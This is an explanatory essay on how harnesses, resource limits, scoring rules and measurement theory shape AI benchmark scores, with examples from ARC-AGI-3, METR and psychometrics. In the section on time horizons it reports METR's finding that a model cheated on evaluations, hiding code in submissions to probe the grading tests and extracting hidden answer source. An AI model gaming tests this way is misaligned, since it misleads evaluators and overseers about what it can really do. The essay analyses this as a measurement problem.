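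On each turn, the harness sends the model the current screen as text and some record of the game so far. The model replies with the name of an action, plus a pair of coordinates for the one action that needs them. If a structured reply is invalid, the harness prompts the model again, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*. Otherwise it passes the action to the game, collects the new screen and starts the next turn. By default, the model can't run code or search the web. If a model doesn't finish the test, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts the remaining tasks as wrong.

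The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with the median for people who completed the level. The Decoder reports that the formula squares this ratio, so a model that takes twice as many actions as that median gets a quarter of the credit for the level.

### Two settings that tripled a score

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The score puzzled the company because the same model had finished a Pokémon game, so it looked at what the harness did between turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

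Suppose the model works out on turn 10 that touching a blue tile opens a door. Unless it writes this in its notes, it has to work it out again on turn 11 from the record of its moves. By turn 200, the harness may have deleted the moves that revealed what the tile does.

OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning retained and with *compaction*, which summarises a long history instead of deleting part of it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

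ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But a common interface can suit one company's models better than another's. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models, without features that the interface for Claude already had, which would have made the harness less neutral than it looked.

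### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores are for the Semi-Private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the companies whose models it tests.

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserved the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacted long conversations. OpenAI had turned on the same two features in July.

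The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, "max" for the Standard harness and "high" for the other. The full results allow a comparison at the same level:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
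| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The gap between harnesses is about 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort, so the better memory does not add a fixed number of points. Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. One plausible reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to think the game through again on every turn, and more effort per turn partly makes up for this. Another is that the Provider Adapter scores are all so close to 100% that effort had little room to raise them. Oddly, Astra did worse with low effort than with no effort under the Standard harness. This may be chance, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

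The 62.7% is evidence of how well Astra plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down. It seems to be good at choosing what to note. ARC Prize found that it developed its own shorthand, with notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the time, its position and whether it was carrying anything. The 99.9% is evidence of how well it plays with the memory OpenAI designed for it.

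Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. But many news reports compared 7.8% with 99.9%, which mixes a change of model with a change of harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, citing the higher score. This is consistent with its argument in July that tests should use the settings customers get in its products. ARC Prize now reports both scores and called both state of the art. It described Astra as meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence). It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It also believes that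 a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

Which harness gives the fairer test depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The people who played these games remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter harness seems closer to the human test in that respect. Having to rebuild a plan on every turn also meets Millière and Rathkopf's first condition for an auxiliary demand, because performance rose a great deal without it. Their second condition, that the demand be separate from the capability being tested, is more debatable, because deciding what to remember is arguably part of acting intelligently over a long task.

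### The model or the system

Another concern is that a harness's designers may have done some of the model's work. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness presumably contained strategies that suited the first game. Retained reasoning and compaction, by contrast, contain nothing about any particular game. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, drew a similar distinction between harnesses built for a benchmark and general settings in a company's interface.

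Some harnesses are general but give the model much more than memory. Strands Agents, an open-source project, has a harness that lets the model write files and scripts. Its developers report that the harness raised Claude Opus 5's score to 99.95%, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra used four programs to find routes, deal with combat, deal with moving patrols, and check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize says these results describe the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

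No score on a long task describes the model alone, because even the Standard harness determines what the model can remember. An evaluator can still compare different models in the same harness, or different harnesses with the same model. But neither comparison is certain to predict a company's results very well if the company uses the model in its own harness.

Later results show that the choice of harness can also change the ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for two more models and a Standard score for a third. The table adds the third model's other score from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. The harness was presumably the Provider Adapter, since the score is so far above the Standard one.

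| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumably) |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness and about two points lower with the other. The two-point gap probably means little, because both models solve nearly everything with that harness. ARC Prize's own results table makes the comparison harder by putting one ARC-AGI-3 score per model in a single column. It shows Sol's Standard score of 7.78% and a score of 99.95% for GPT-6, so someone reading down the column would make the same mistake as the news reports.

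### When a model runs out of room

A harness also limits how much a model can write, spend or compute. A model that fails within those limits may lack the capability being tested, or the limits may have prevented it from using that capability. Researchers argued for much of 2025 about which explanation accounted for one study's results.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on this puzzle and three others. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked each one.

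The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size, they began to reason less, even though they were well below their output limits. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had a basic limit.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the failures came from the test. One of the other puzzles is to get pairs of people across a river under certain rules. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the study included such cases and counted them as failures. On the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes wrote that they were leaving out moves to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one, though he presented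 this as a preliminary test.

If each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, a full answer for ten disks needs about 10,000 tokens, which fits easily within the 64,000-token output limit that the study set for Claude and DeepSeek-R1. The answer for 13 disks needs about 82,000 and does not fit. So we can't tell from a failure at 13 disks whether the model could have solved the puzzle with more room, but the limit doesn't explain a failure at ten.

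Accuracy on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles may fall partly because small mistakes accumulate. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete seven disks without an error in 88% of attempts, ten disks in 36% and 13 disks in 0.03%. Its accuracy would collapse as the puzzle grew, even though it was just as reliable on every move. But neither an output limit nor the length of the answer explains why, in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could get around 100 moves right on the Tower of Hanoi yet went wrong within about five moves on a river puzzle with a much shorter solution.

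*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later rerun by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, gave some support to both sides. Models solved the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was very long, but they still had trouble at around eight disks. When the river puzzles had solutions, however, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The original study was therefore probably right that these models had difficulty carrying out long procedures, and wrong to treat their failures on the larger river puzzles as evidence of this.

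Tools make a score harder to interpret. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in a comment on the original study, describe a model that declared a puzzle impossible when it could only write text, then solved it and harder versions once it had tools. This shows that the model could find and use a method, but not that it could carry out the steps itself, which is what the original study tested. A programmer would mostly care about the first ability, while someone studying how models reason might care more about the second.

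#### Memory, time and money

The computer an agent works on can also affect its score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that a model does by typing commands. It ran the same model with the same harness and changed how much computing power and memory each task could use. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit, a larger difference than the gap between some leading models.

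Part of the difference came from crashes. With strict limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure problems, compared with 0.5% when there was no cap. But once the limits were about three times the recommended amount, further increases raised the score by more than the fall in crashes could explain, because the model could now use methods that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. Tight limits favour a model that writes lean code from scratch over one that uses a standard package, and generous limits do the reverse. Crashes are a fault in the test, whereas allowing memory-heavy methods changes what it measures. On SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory, giving the model five times as much memory raised the score by only about 1.5 points.

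Evaluators also have limited budgets. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, although every Astra run in the table above cost more. Had ARC Prize stopped those runs at the cap and marked the remaining tasks wrong, Astra's scores would probably have been lower for a reason unrelated to its ability to play. The drop would have been larger under the Standard harness, where runs were more expensive.

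The opposite problem arises when a developer reports results obtained with more reasoning effort than customers can buy. According to TNW, OpenAI at one point changed Sol's score on the ExploitBench benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5% in its launch post for Astra. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't offer commercially for Sol. It may be useful evidence of the model's limits, but customers shouldn't expect to match it.

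### Three time horizons from the same attempts

The scoring rule can change the result greatly, even after the model has finished. When METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

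METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and passes by cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon exaggerates such differences because it is the task length at which the model's success curve crosses 50%, and a small change in the curve can move that point a long way.

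Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats assumes something about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting these attempts as failures, METR's usual practice, assumes the model would have failed every time. That is probably too harsh, since a model may cheat on a task it could have solved. Counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded every time. Discarding them is fair only if the model is equally likely to cheat on tasks it can and can't solve. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts will make it look more capable than it is.

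Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so estimates far above that length depend mainly on extending the curve. The results also depend on whether METR detected all the cheating, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. For these reasons, it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

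METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks, as Anthropic did with the leaked answers to BrowseComp. The cheating may also be informative, because finding a hidden test suite takes some skill, and an evaluator concerned about hacking would not want to record it simply as a failure.

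### Correct work that fails, and incomplete work that passes

Cheating produces passes that a model didn't earn, but faulty tests can also mark correct solutions as failures. In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, its suggested replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and found such tests there too.

Such faults can distort comparisons as well as lower scores. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's tasks have tests that no legitimate solution can pass, and these faults are unrelated to difficulty. A model that would otherwise solve 90% of all the tasks scores 72%, and one that would otherwise solve 80% scores 64%. But if the weaker model looks up the hidden tests for the faulty tasks, it can reach 84% and overtake the stronger one. A rule against cheating matters most on these tasks, because a model that follows it cannot pass them.

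Scoring rules also differ in how they treat partly correct work. With *full credit* only, a model must meet every requirement of a task to get any marks for it. With *partial credit*, it gets some marks for the requirements it meets. Consider ten tasks with ten requirements each. Model A meets nine requirements on every task, and model B meets all ten on five tasks and none on the other five. With partial credit, A scores 90% and B scores 50%. With full credit only, A scores 0% and B still scores 50%.

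Whether A or B is more useful depends on which requirement is missing and how easily someone can supply it. If A always leaves the date off a report, its user can add it in seconds. If A's reports each contain one false figure, the user may have to check everything. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, gives a submission zero on its main measure if it contains a material factual error, such as an invented citation, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

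OpenAI used a partial-credit measure when it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. The two scores also covered different sets of tasks. Astra's covered all 122, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine on which a fallback model had been used in place of Fable. If Fable had averaged 50% on the 113 tasks, its average over all 122 would be between 46.3% and 53.7%, depending on how it did on the other nine, and that range is wider than Astra's lead. Fable is unlikely to have got all nine completely right or completely wrong, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it can't be determined from the published averages.

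## Varying the conditions to tell the explanations apart

In the 1940s and 1950s, psychologists flashed words on a screen for a fraction of a second and found that people needed longer exposures to identify taboo words than neutral ones. Some attributed this to *perceptual defence*, the idea that a word's emotional character makes it harder to perceive. But the participants might have seen the taboo words and been reluctant to say them aloud to a stranger.

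Garner, Hake and Eriksen discussed this problem in *Operationism and the Concept of Perception* (1956), which introduced the term *converging operations*. These are different experimental procedures chosen so that together they rule out rival explanations of a response. Here, the experimenter could swap the responses, so that participants say a neutral word when they see a taboo word, and vice versa. If the taboo word is harder to see, it will still need the longer exposure. If it is harder to say, the neutral word will now need the longer exposure, because participants have to answer it with the taboo word.

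The swap rules out only the rival explanation it was designed for. Taboo words were also rare in print, so people may have recognised them slowly for lack of practice. Swapping the responses wouldn't reveal that, but comparing the taboo words with equally rare neutral words would. Natsoulas (1965), in *Converging Operations for Perceptual Defense*, judged later experiments mainly by whether they excluded reluctance to respond. He concluded that they all needed a further procedure to exclude another rival explanation before anyone could attribute the results to perception. Proffitt and Bertenthal (1990), in *Converging operations revisited*, discuss the same strategy for studying infants, who can't report what they see.

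Repeating the original experiment with a hundred more taboo words would have made the difference in exposure times more certain, but it would not have ruled out any explanation of it. Agreement between different measures isn't enough either. Green, in *Operationism again*, objects that if a concept is nothing more than the operations that measure it, there is nothing for several operations to converge on. Their agreement would mean no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around their belly both reading 37. Agreement becomes informative when there is reason to expect it under one explanation but not another.

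### Thirty prompts and one untested rival

Eriksen later helped devise the flanker task, in which people respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. For example, they press one key for X or C and another for B or V. People are slower with BBCBB than with XXCXX because the surrounding Bs are assigned to the other key.

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave this task to six open models from 2024. They combined three wordings of the instructions with ten layouts to make 30 prompts. The models were almost perfect on strings like XXCXX but got only about 40% to 60% right on strings like BBCBB, which is close to guessing between the two keys. People get about 93% to 96% right.

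The researchers suggest that the models have difficulty suppressing a response, but add that the models may instead have trouble with the idea of a centre. The 30 prompts make it unlikely that one odd wording caused the errors, but they can't separate these two explanations, because every version required the model to find the middle letter. Asking the model only to name the middle letter of BBCBB would help. If it can do that reliably but still chooses the wrong key, the surrounding letters are probably the problem.

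The study also included a card-sorting task in which the sorting rule changes without warning. The models got between 27% and 44% of the cards right, compared with 70% to 80% for people. Failing two such different tasks is better evidence than failing one, and seems to support the view that the models were bad at controlling their responses in general. However, the researchers deliberately didn't prompt the models to reason in writing, because the human versions require quick answers. The lack of written reasoning could also explain both failures.

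### One score and its rivals

Suppose a model scores 80% on a chemistry benchmark with four options per question. The model was allowed to search the web during the test, and its developer chose the prompt. The table lists four other possible explanations for the score, besides the model knowing the chemistry.

| Rival explanation | Condition to vary | Result if the rival is right | Result if the model knows the chemistry |
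|---|---|---|---|
| Clues in the options give the answers away | Remove the options and mark written answers | Large fall | Small fall |
| The model remembers the items | Write new items of equal difficulty | Large fall | Little change |
| The model finds the answers online | Turn off web search | Large fall | Little change |
| The developer picked an unusually favourable prompt | Use several other reasonable prompts | Fall on most of them | Little change |

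Each change leaves most of the other explanations untested. A model that looks up chemistry facts online can also answer new items, so a high score on them doesn't show that it could answer them without searching. A model that remembers an item may remember the text of its answer, so removing the options wouldn't necessarily reveal that it had seen the item before. Running five more chemistry benchmarks with four options, web search and the same prompt would produce much more data but test only the explanation in the second row, and only if the model hadn't seen those benchmarks too.

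The predictions also depend on auxiliary assumptions, which may need their own tests. Suppose the model scores 80% on the old items and 60% on new ones. The model may have remembered the old items, or the new ones may be harder, as with the new ConceptARC puzzles. The evaluator could give both sets to an older model whose training data ended before the benchmark came out. If that model scores 50% on the old items and 48% on the new ones, greater difficulty accounts for about two points of the first model's 20-point drop, and exposure to the old items accounts for the other 18 or so. This assumes that whatever makes the new items harder affects both models equally. Testing several older models would make that assumption safer but wouldn't prove it.

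### How much depends on the prompts and items

To rule out a favourable prompt as the explanation for a score, an evaluator needs to know roughly how much prompts affect results. *Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and others developed in a 1972 book, provides a way to calculate this. In the simplest design for AI, every model answers every item under every prompt. The evaluator then separates the variation in the results by source, such as the model, the item or the prompt.

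Some models do better overall, and this part is σ²m. Some prompts suit one model more than another, which is the interaction between models and prompts, σ²mp. Similarly, σ²mi reflects items that are unusually easy or hard for particular models. The remainder, σ²res, includes random variation between runs. Items and prompts that are harder for every model alike don't matter to a comparison of models, so they drop out. With np prompts and ni items, the generalizability coefficient is

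G = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mp/np + σ²mi/ni + σ²res/(np·ni)).

A coefficient near 1 means that a new set of prompts and items would give almost the same comparison between the models. As an invented example, suppose the four variances are 40, 20, 200 and 300 squared percentage points. The last column shows the smallest gap between two models' scores that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Design | Answers per model | Coefficient | Gap needed between two models |
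|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 100 items | 100 | 0.62 | 14 points |
| 1 prompt, 1,000 items | 1,000 | 0.66 | 13 points |
| 5 prompts, 100 items | 500 | 0.86 | 7 points |

Using ten times as many items hardly helps, because it doesn't reduce the error that comes from the prompt. With one prompt, the coefficient cannot exceed 40/60, or 0.67. Five prompts give a much higher coefficient with half as many answers as the thousand-item test.

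This advice is for anyone comparing the models across prompts in general. For a buyer who will always use one particular prompt, how well that prompt suits each model is part of what the buyer wants to measure. The 20 then counts as real difference rather than error, and the same 100 answers give a coefficient of 60/65, or 0.92, because a score's reliability, like its validity, depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it.

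*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires alternative prompts to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, so that they all measure the same construct. Averaging over these prompts reduces the error, but it doesn't remove the effect of a choice that stays fixed, such as the temperature or the scoring method. The paper therefore recommends also reporting how the result changes when the evaluator varies that choice.

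Running the same items again reduces another part of the error. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the variance of a benchmark score as

(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

where n is the number of items, k is the number of attempts at each, μ is the average chance of success and σ² is how much that chance varies between items. With 100 items, an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 between items, one attempt at each item gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. Ten attempts reduce it to about 3.3, and no number of attempts can reduce it below 3. The remaining error comes from having only 100 items.

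When a second language model marks the answers, the evaluator also has to account for the judge, which may score one system generously and another harshly. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that only adding judges, not items, will help with this. It also uses three runs of each combination, because with a single run an evaluator can't tell a lasting preference for a system on a particular item from noise.

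Estimates of these variances for current models are still rough. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four safety benchmarks in four kinds of harness, or scaffolding. The coefficient was only 0.25. The largest part of the variance, about 59%, came from the interaction between models and benchmarks, so a model that looked safer than the others on one benchmark often didn't on another. That is a good reason to distrust a single overall safety score based on these tests.

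However, the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, which is nearly the whole range. The estimate rose to 0.58 when the researchers left out the sycophancy benchmark, and fell to zero when they put back data they had excluded. Five models provide very little information about how much models differ, however many answers each one gives. *Ask Which, Not How Good* raises the same problem. It estimates error from tens of thousands of pieces of information, but estimates the differences between systems from one fewer than the number of systems.

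*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports a smaller effect of prompts. It used three types of prompt, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and argues that the variance due to prompts, including their interactions with the models, was small compared with other sources. But the study measured differences between the items and treated both the models and the prompts as sources of error. It therefore measures how consistently models and prompts distinguish between the items, and doesn't show that one prompt is enough to rank the models.

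A high coefficient doesn't show what the models differ in. If only one developer trained on the benchmark's answers, its model would do better under every prompt and on most items. The calculation would count that advantage as a stable difference between models (σ²m). Researchers need other evidence to connect the stable part of a score to a construct.

### Correlations and hidden factors

Correlations with other tests provide one kind of evidence. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that tests of the same construct should agree closely even when their methods differ (*convergent* evidence), while tests of different constructs should agree much less even when they share a method (*discriminant* evidence). For example, scores on a multiple-choice chemistry test should correlate more strongly with scores on written chemistry problems than with scores on a multiple-choice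 history test.

The second pattern is hard to find in language models because larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined public leaderboard results on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It was 0.93 between two tasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list, and 0.11 between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying. When Kearns adjusted for the models' size, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement but far from all of it.

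A *latent factor model* tries to explain such correlations by a few hidden quantities. It treats each benchmark score as a weighted sum of these factors plus error:

scoreᵢ = λᵢ₁F₁ + λᵢ₂F₂ + … + λᵢₖFₖ + eᵢ.

Here F₁ to Fₖ are a model's levels on the factors, and each weight λ is how much task i depends on one of them. The researcher estimates all of these from the scores. Using a standard version of this method, Kearns found that one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared and had the largest weight on 15 of the 19 tasks. The models' size predicted their levels on this factor moderately well (an R² of 0.47), and Kearns thinks that the factor mostly stands in for size, which would be a reason not to call it general intelligence.

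His alternative model lets size influence the factors, which in turn influence the scores, and uses an S-shaped curve so that scores can level off near the bottom and top of the scale. With both changes, the single dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns credits this to the combined model. But when he used the S-shaped curve without the size term, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve apparently split up the dominant factor, not the treatment of size.

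Kearns also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. For each task in turn, he fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores and used it to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for the rival method, which condenses the scores into components without allowing for measurement error, and 3.56 for size alone. The improvement over the rival wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The factors seem to carry more information than size, but there is little evidence that his version of them is better than the rival's.

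Even a factor that predicts well needs an interpretation, because the analysis groups tasks without explaining why they belong together. If several tasks share an answer format, for example, the factor could reflect skill with that format. A different collection of tasks might also produce different groups. To find out whether a factor reflects reasoning, a researcher needs some prior idea of what reasoning should and shouldn't be related to.

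### Stating the theory first

A *nomological network* is a theory of how a construct relates to other constructs and to things researchers can observe. Cronbach and Meehl proposed it as the basis of construct validity. In their anxiety test example, the expected link with an established anxiety scale and the absence of a link with social class are two small parts of such a network.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that benchmark designers should write down the network before they write the items. For reasoning, he suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used three-level account of human mental abilities. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, make up broad capabilities such as reasoning, and a general factor explains why the broad capabilities correlate.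 Under this theory, a benchmark consisting only of sequences would cover just part of reasoning. The theory also predicts, among other things, that reasoning scores are related to separate measures of working memory.

This gives the evaluator predictions that could be wrong. It also gives the word "reasoning" a meaning without assuming that it corresponds to a single thing inside the model. Both are advantages over naming a factor after seeing the results.

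This is a theory of people, and Freiesleben accepts that applying it to language models is a substantial assumption. He defends it as a starting point because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense, but he expects the network for models may eventually look different.

People can repeat about seven digits in order and about five in reverse, and psychologists use the two tasks as related measures of memory. In De Langis and colleagues' tests, the models repeated 50 digits in order almost perfectly, but the smaller ones became less accurate in reverse after 15 to 20 digits. One likely reason is that the digits were still in the model's input when it answered. Repeating them in order only required copying, so the task probably didn't measure memory as it does in people.

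When a prediction like this fails, the test may not measure memory in models, or the theory's account of memory may not apply to them. The network has no rule for choosing between these explanations. Denny Borsboom, a psychologist who has criticised this approach, also doubts that a position in a network can identify one construct, because few terms in psychology have relations precise enough to do this. Freiesleben replies that researchers can give the same language model many more tests than they could give a person, and so build a richer network.

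More tests would help if the theory made sharper predictions. Nearly all benchmarks correlate positively among models of very different sizes, so the prediction that reasoning should correlate with working memory is easy to satisfy. A theory would be much more informative if it predicted which models would be good at one and bad at the other. Freiesleben makes a philosophical case for the method and doesn't report testing a network on models, so we don't yet know whether anyone can build a network that is precise enough.

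### Annotating the demands before the test

Another approach starts by rating the test items. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics describing increasing levels of demand for a range of capabilities, and had a language model use them to rate each item on every capability. They then looked at how a system's success rate changed as each demand increased, and used the resulting profile to predict its performance on new tasks.

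The levels are based on the content of the item, not on how many systems failed it. This addresses the complaint that item response theory can rank items by difficulty without explaining what makes them difficult. It also makes some shortcuts easier to spot. If a system usually fails items that demand a high level of reasoning but passes nearly all such items in one benchmark, that benchmark may contain clues, or the system may have seen its answers.

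*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from capabilities to *propensities*, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. More of a capability should never hurt, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. Suppose the task is to choose the bet with the highest average payout from $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The averages are $10, $15 and $5, so the second bet is best. A very cautious system would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500. Either could make the wrong choice despite being able to calculate the averages.

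The researchers give each item a lower limit bₗ and an upper limit bᵤ for the propensity θ. The probability of success is

P(success) = A × s(a(θ − bₗ)) × s(a(bᵤ − θ))

where s is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number a controls how sharply success falls off near the limits, and A adjusts the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the range. If the upper limit is infinitely high, the second curve stays at 1 and the formula becomes an ordinary model of capability.

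The researchers used GPT-4.1 to annotate items for four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and willingness to answer questions without knowing the answer. They then pushed models from six families toward or away from each one. Propensities estimated on one benchmark helped predict behaviour on other tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. This fits the earlier example of two OpenAI models with similar accuracy but very different willingness to answer.

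The researchers wrote easy multiple-choice questions so that the models' capabilities wouldn't limit their answers, and they changed the models' propensities on purpose. That is a sensible way to check that the method detects a known difference, but the evidence applies less directly to ordinary benchmarks, which mix harder questions with weaker tendencies. The researchers acknowledge that other factors usually dominate on those benchmarks.

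Annotation also depends on whether the rubric correctly describes what makes an item demanding. The rubrics describe demands in terms that people understand, and a language model applies the rubrics. In Beger and colleagues' grid puzzles, the same problem was much harder for models as an image than as text. A rubric that described only the abstract rule would have given both versions the same demand level. An evaluator could discover the difference by plotting success against annotated demand separately for each format, but only after considering that format might matter.

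### Whether evaluators need to look inside the model

With all of these methods, researchers infer what a model is doing from its outputs. *Interpretability* researchers instead study the activity inside the model. Researchers disagree about whether they need this evidence to identify the process behind an answer.

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, draws on an argument by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine with an enormous table that lists a suitable response to every possible input. The machine could behave exactly like an intelligent person while only looking up entries. If two systems always give the same outputs, no test of their outputs can show which one is reasoning. Konigsberg compares current AI evaluation with psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, when behaviourists refused to study mental processes because they couldn't observe them directly.

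He also explains why people can rely on behaviour when they judge one another. Someone who says they are in pain has a nervous system, a body that can be injured, and a childhood in which they learned what pain is. Those facts support the inference from words to an inner state, but they don't hold for a language model.

Block's argument is sound, but it applies only to systems that agree on every possible input. Most of the rivals considered so far differ on some inputs. For example, a model that has memorised a benchmark behaves differently on new items. A literal lookup table is also impossible for many tasks. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose two 20-digit numbers to add, so a system that reliably adds such numbers must be using some kind of procedure. Konigsberg's case is stronger here, because the outputs alone may not reveal which procedure it is.

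In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that evidence from inside the model can also fit more than one explanation. Researchers looking for beliefs in language models often train a probe on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. Some early probes trained on positive statements failed when other researchers tested them on statements containing "not", so those probes hadn't found a general representation of truth. Later work seems to have overcome much of this problem. But a successful probe might still be detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as whether experts widely believe the statement.

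Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for a practical purpose. A lawyer may proceed as if a client were innocent without believing it. Either state could guide what the lawyer says in court, so finding an internal signal that guides behaviour wouldn't show which one it is. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same when the practical stakes change, while the lawyer may drop an acceptance outside the courtroom. Checking this requires observing behaviour in different contexts, and Friedman and Duede doubt that probes could replace those observations.

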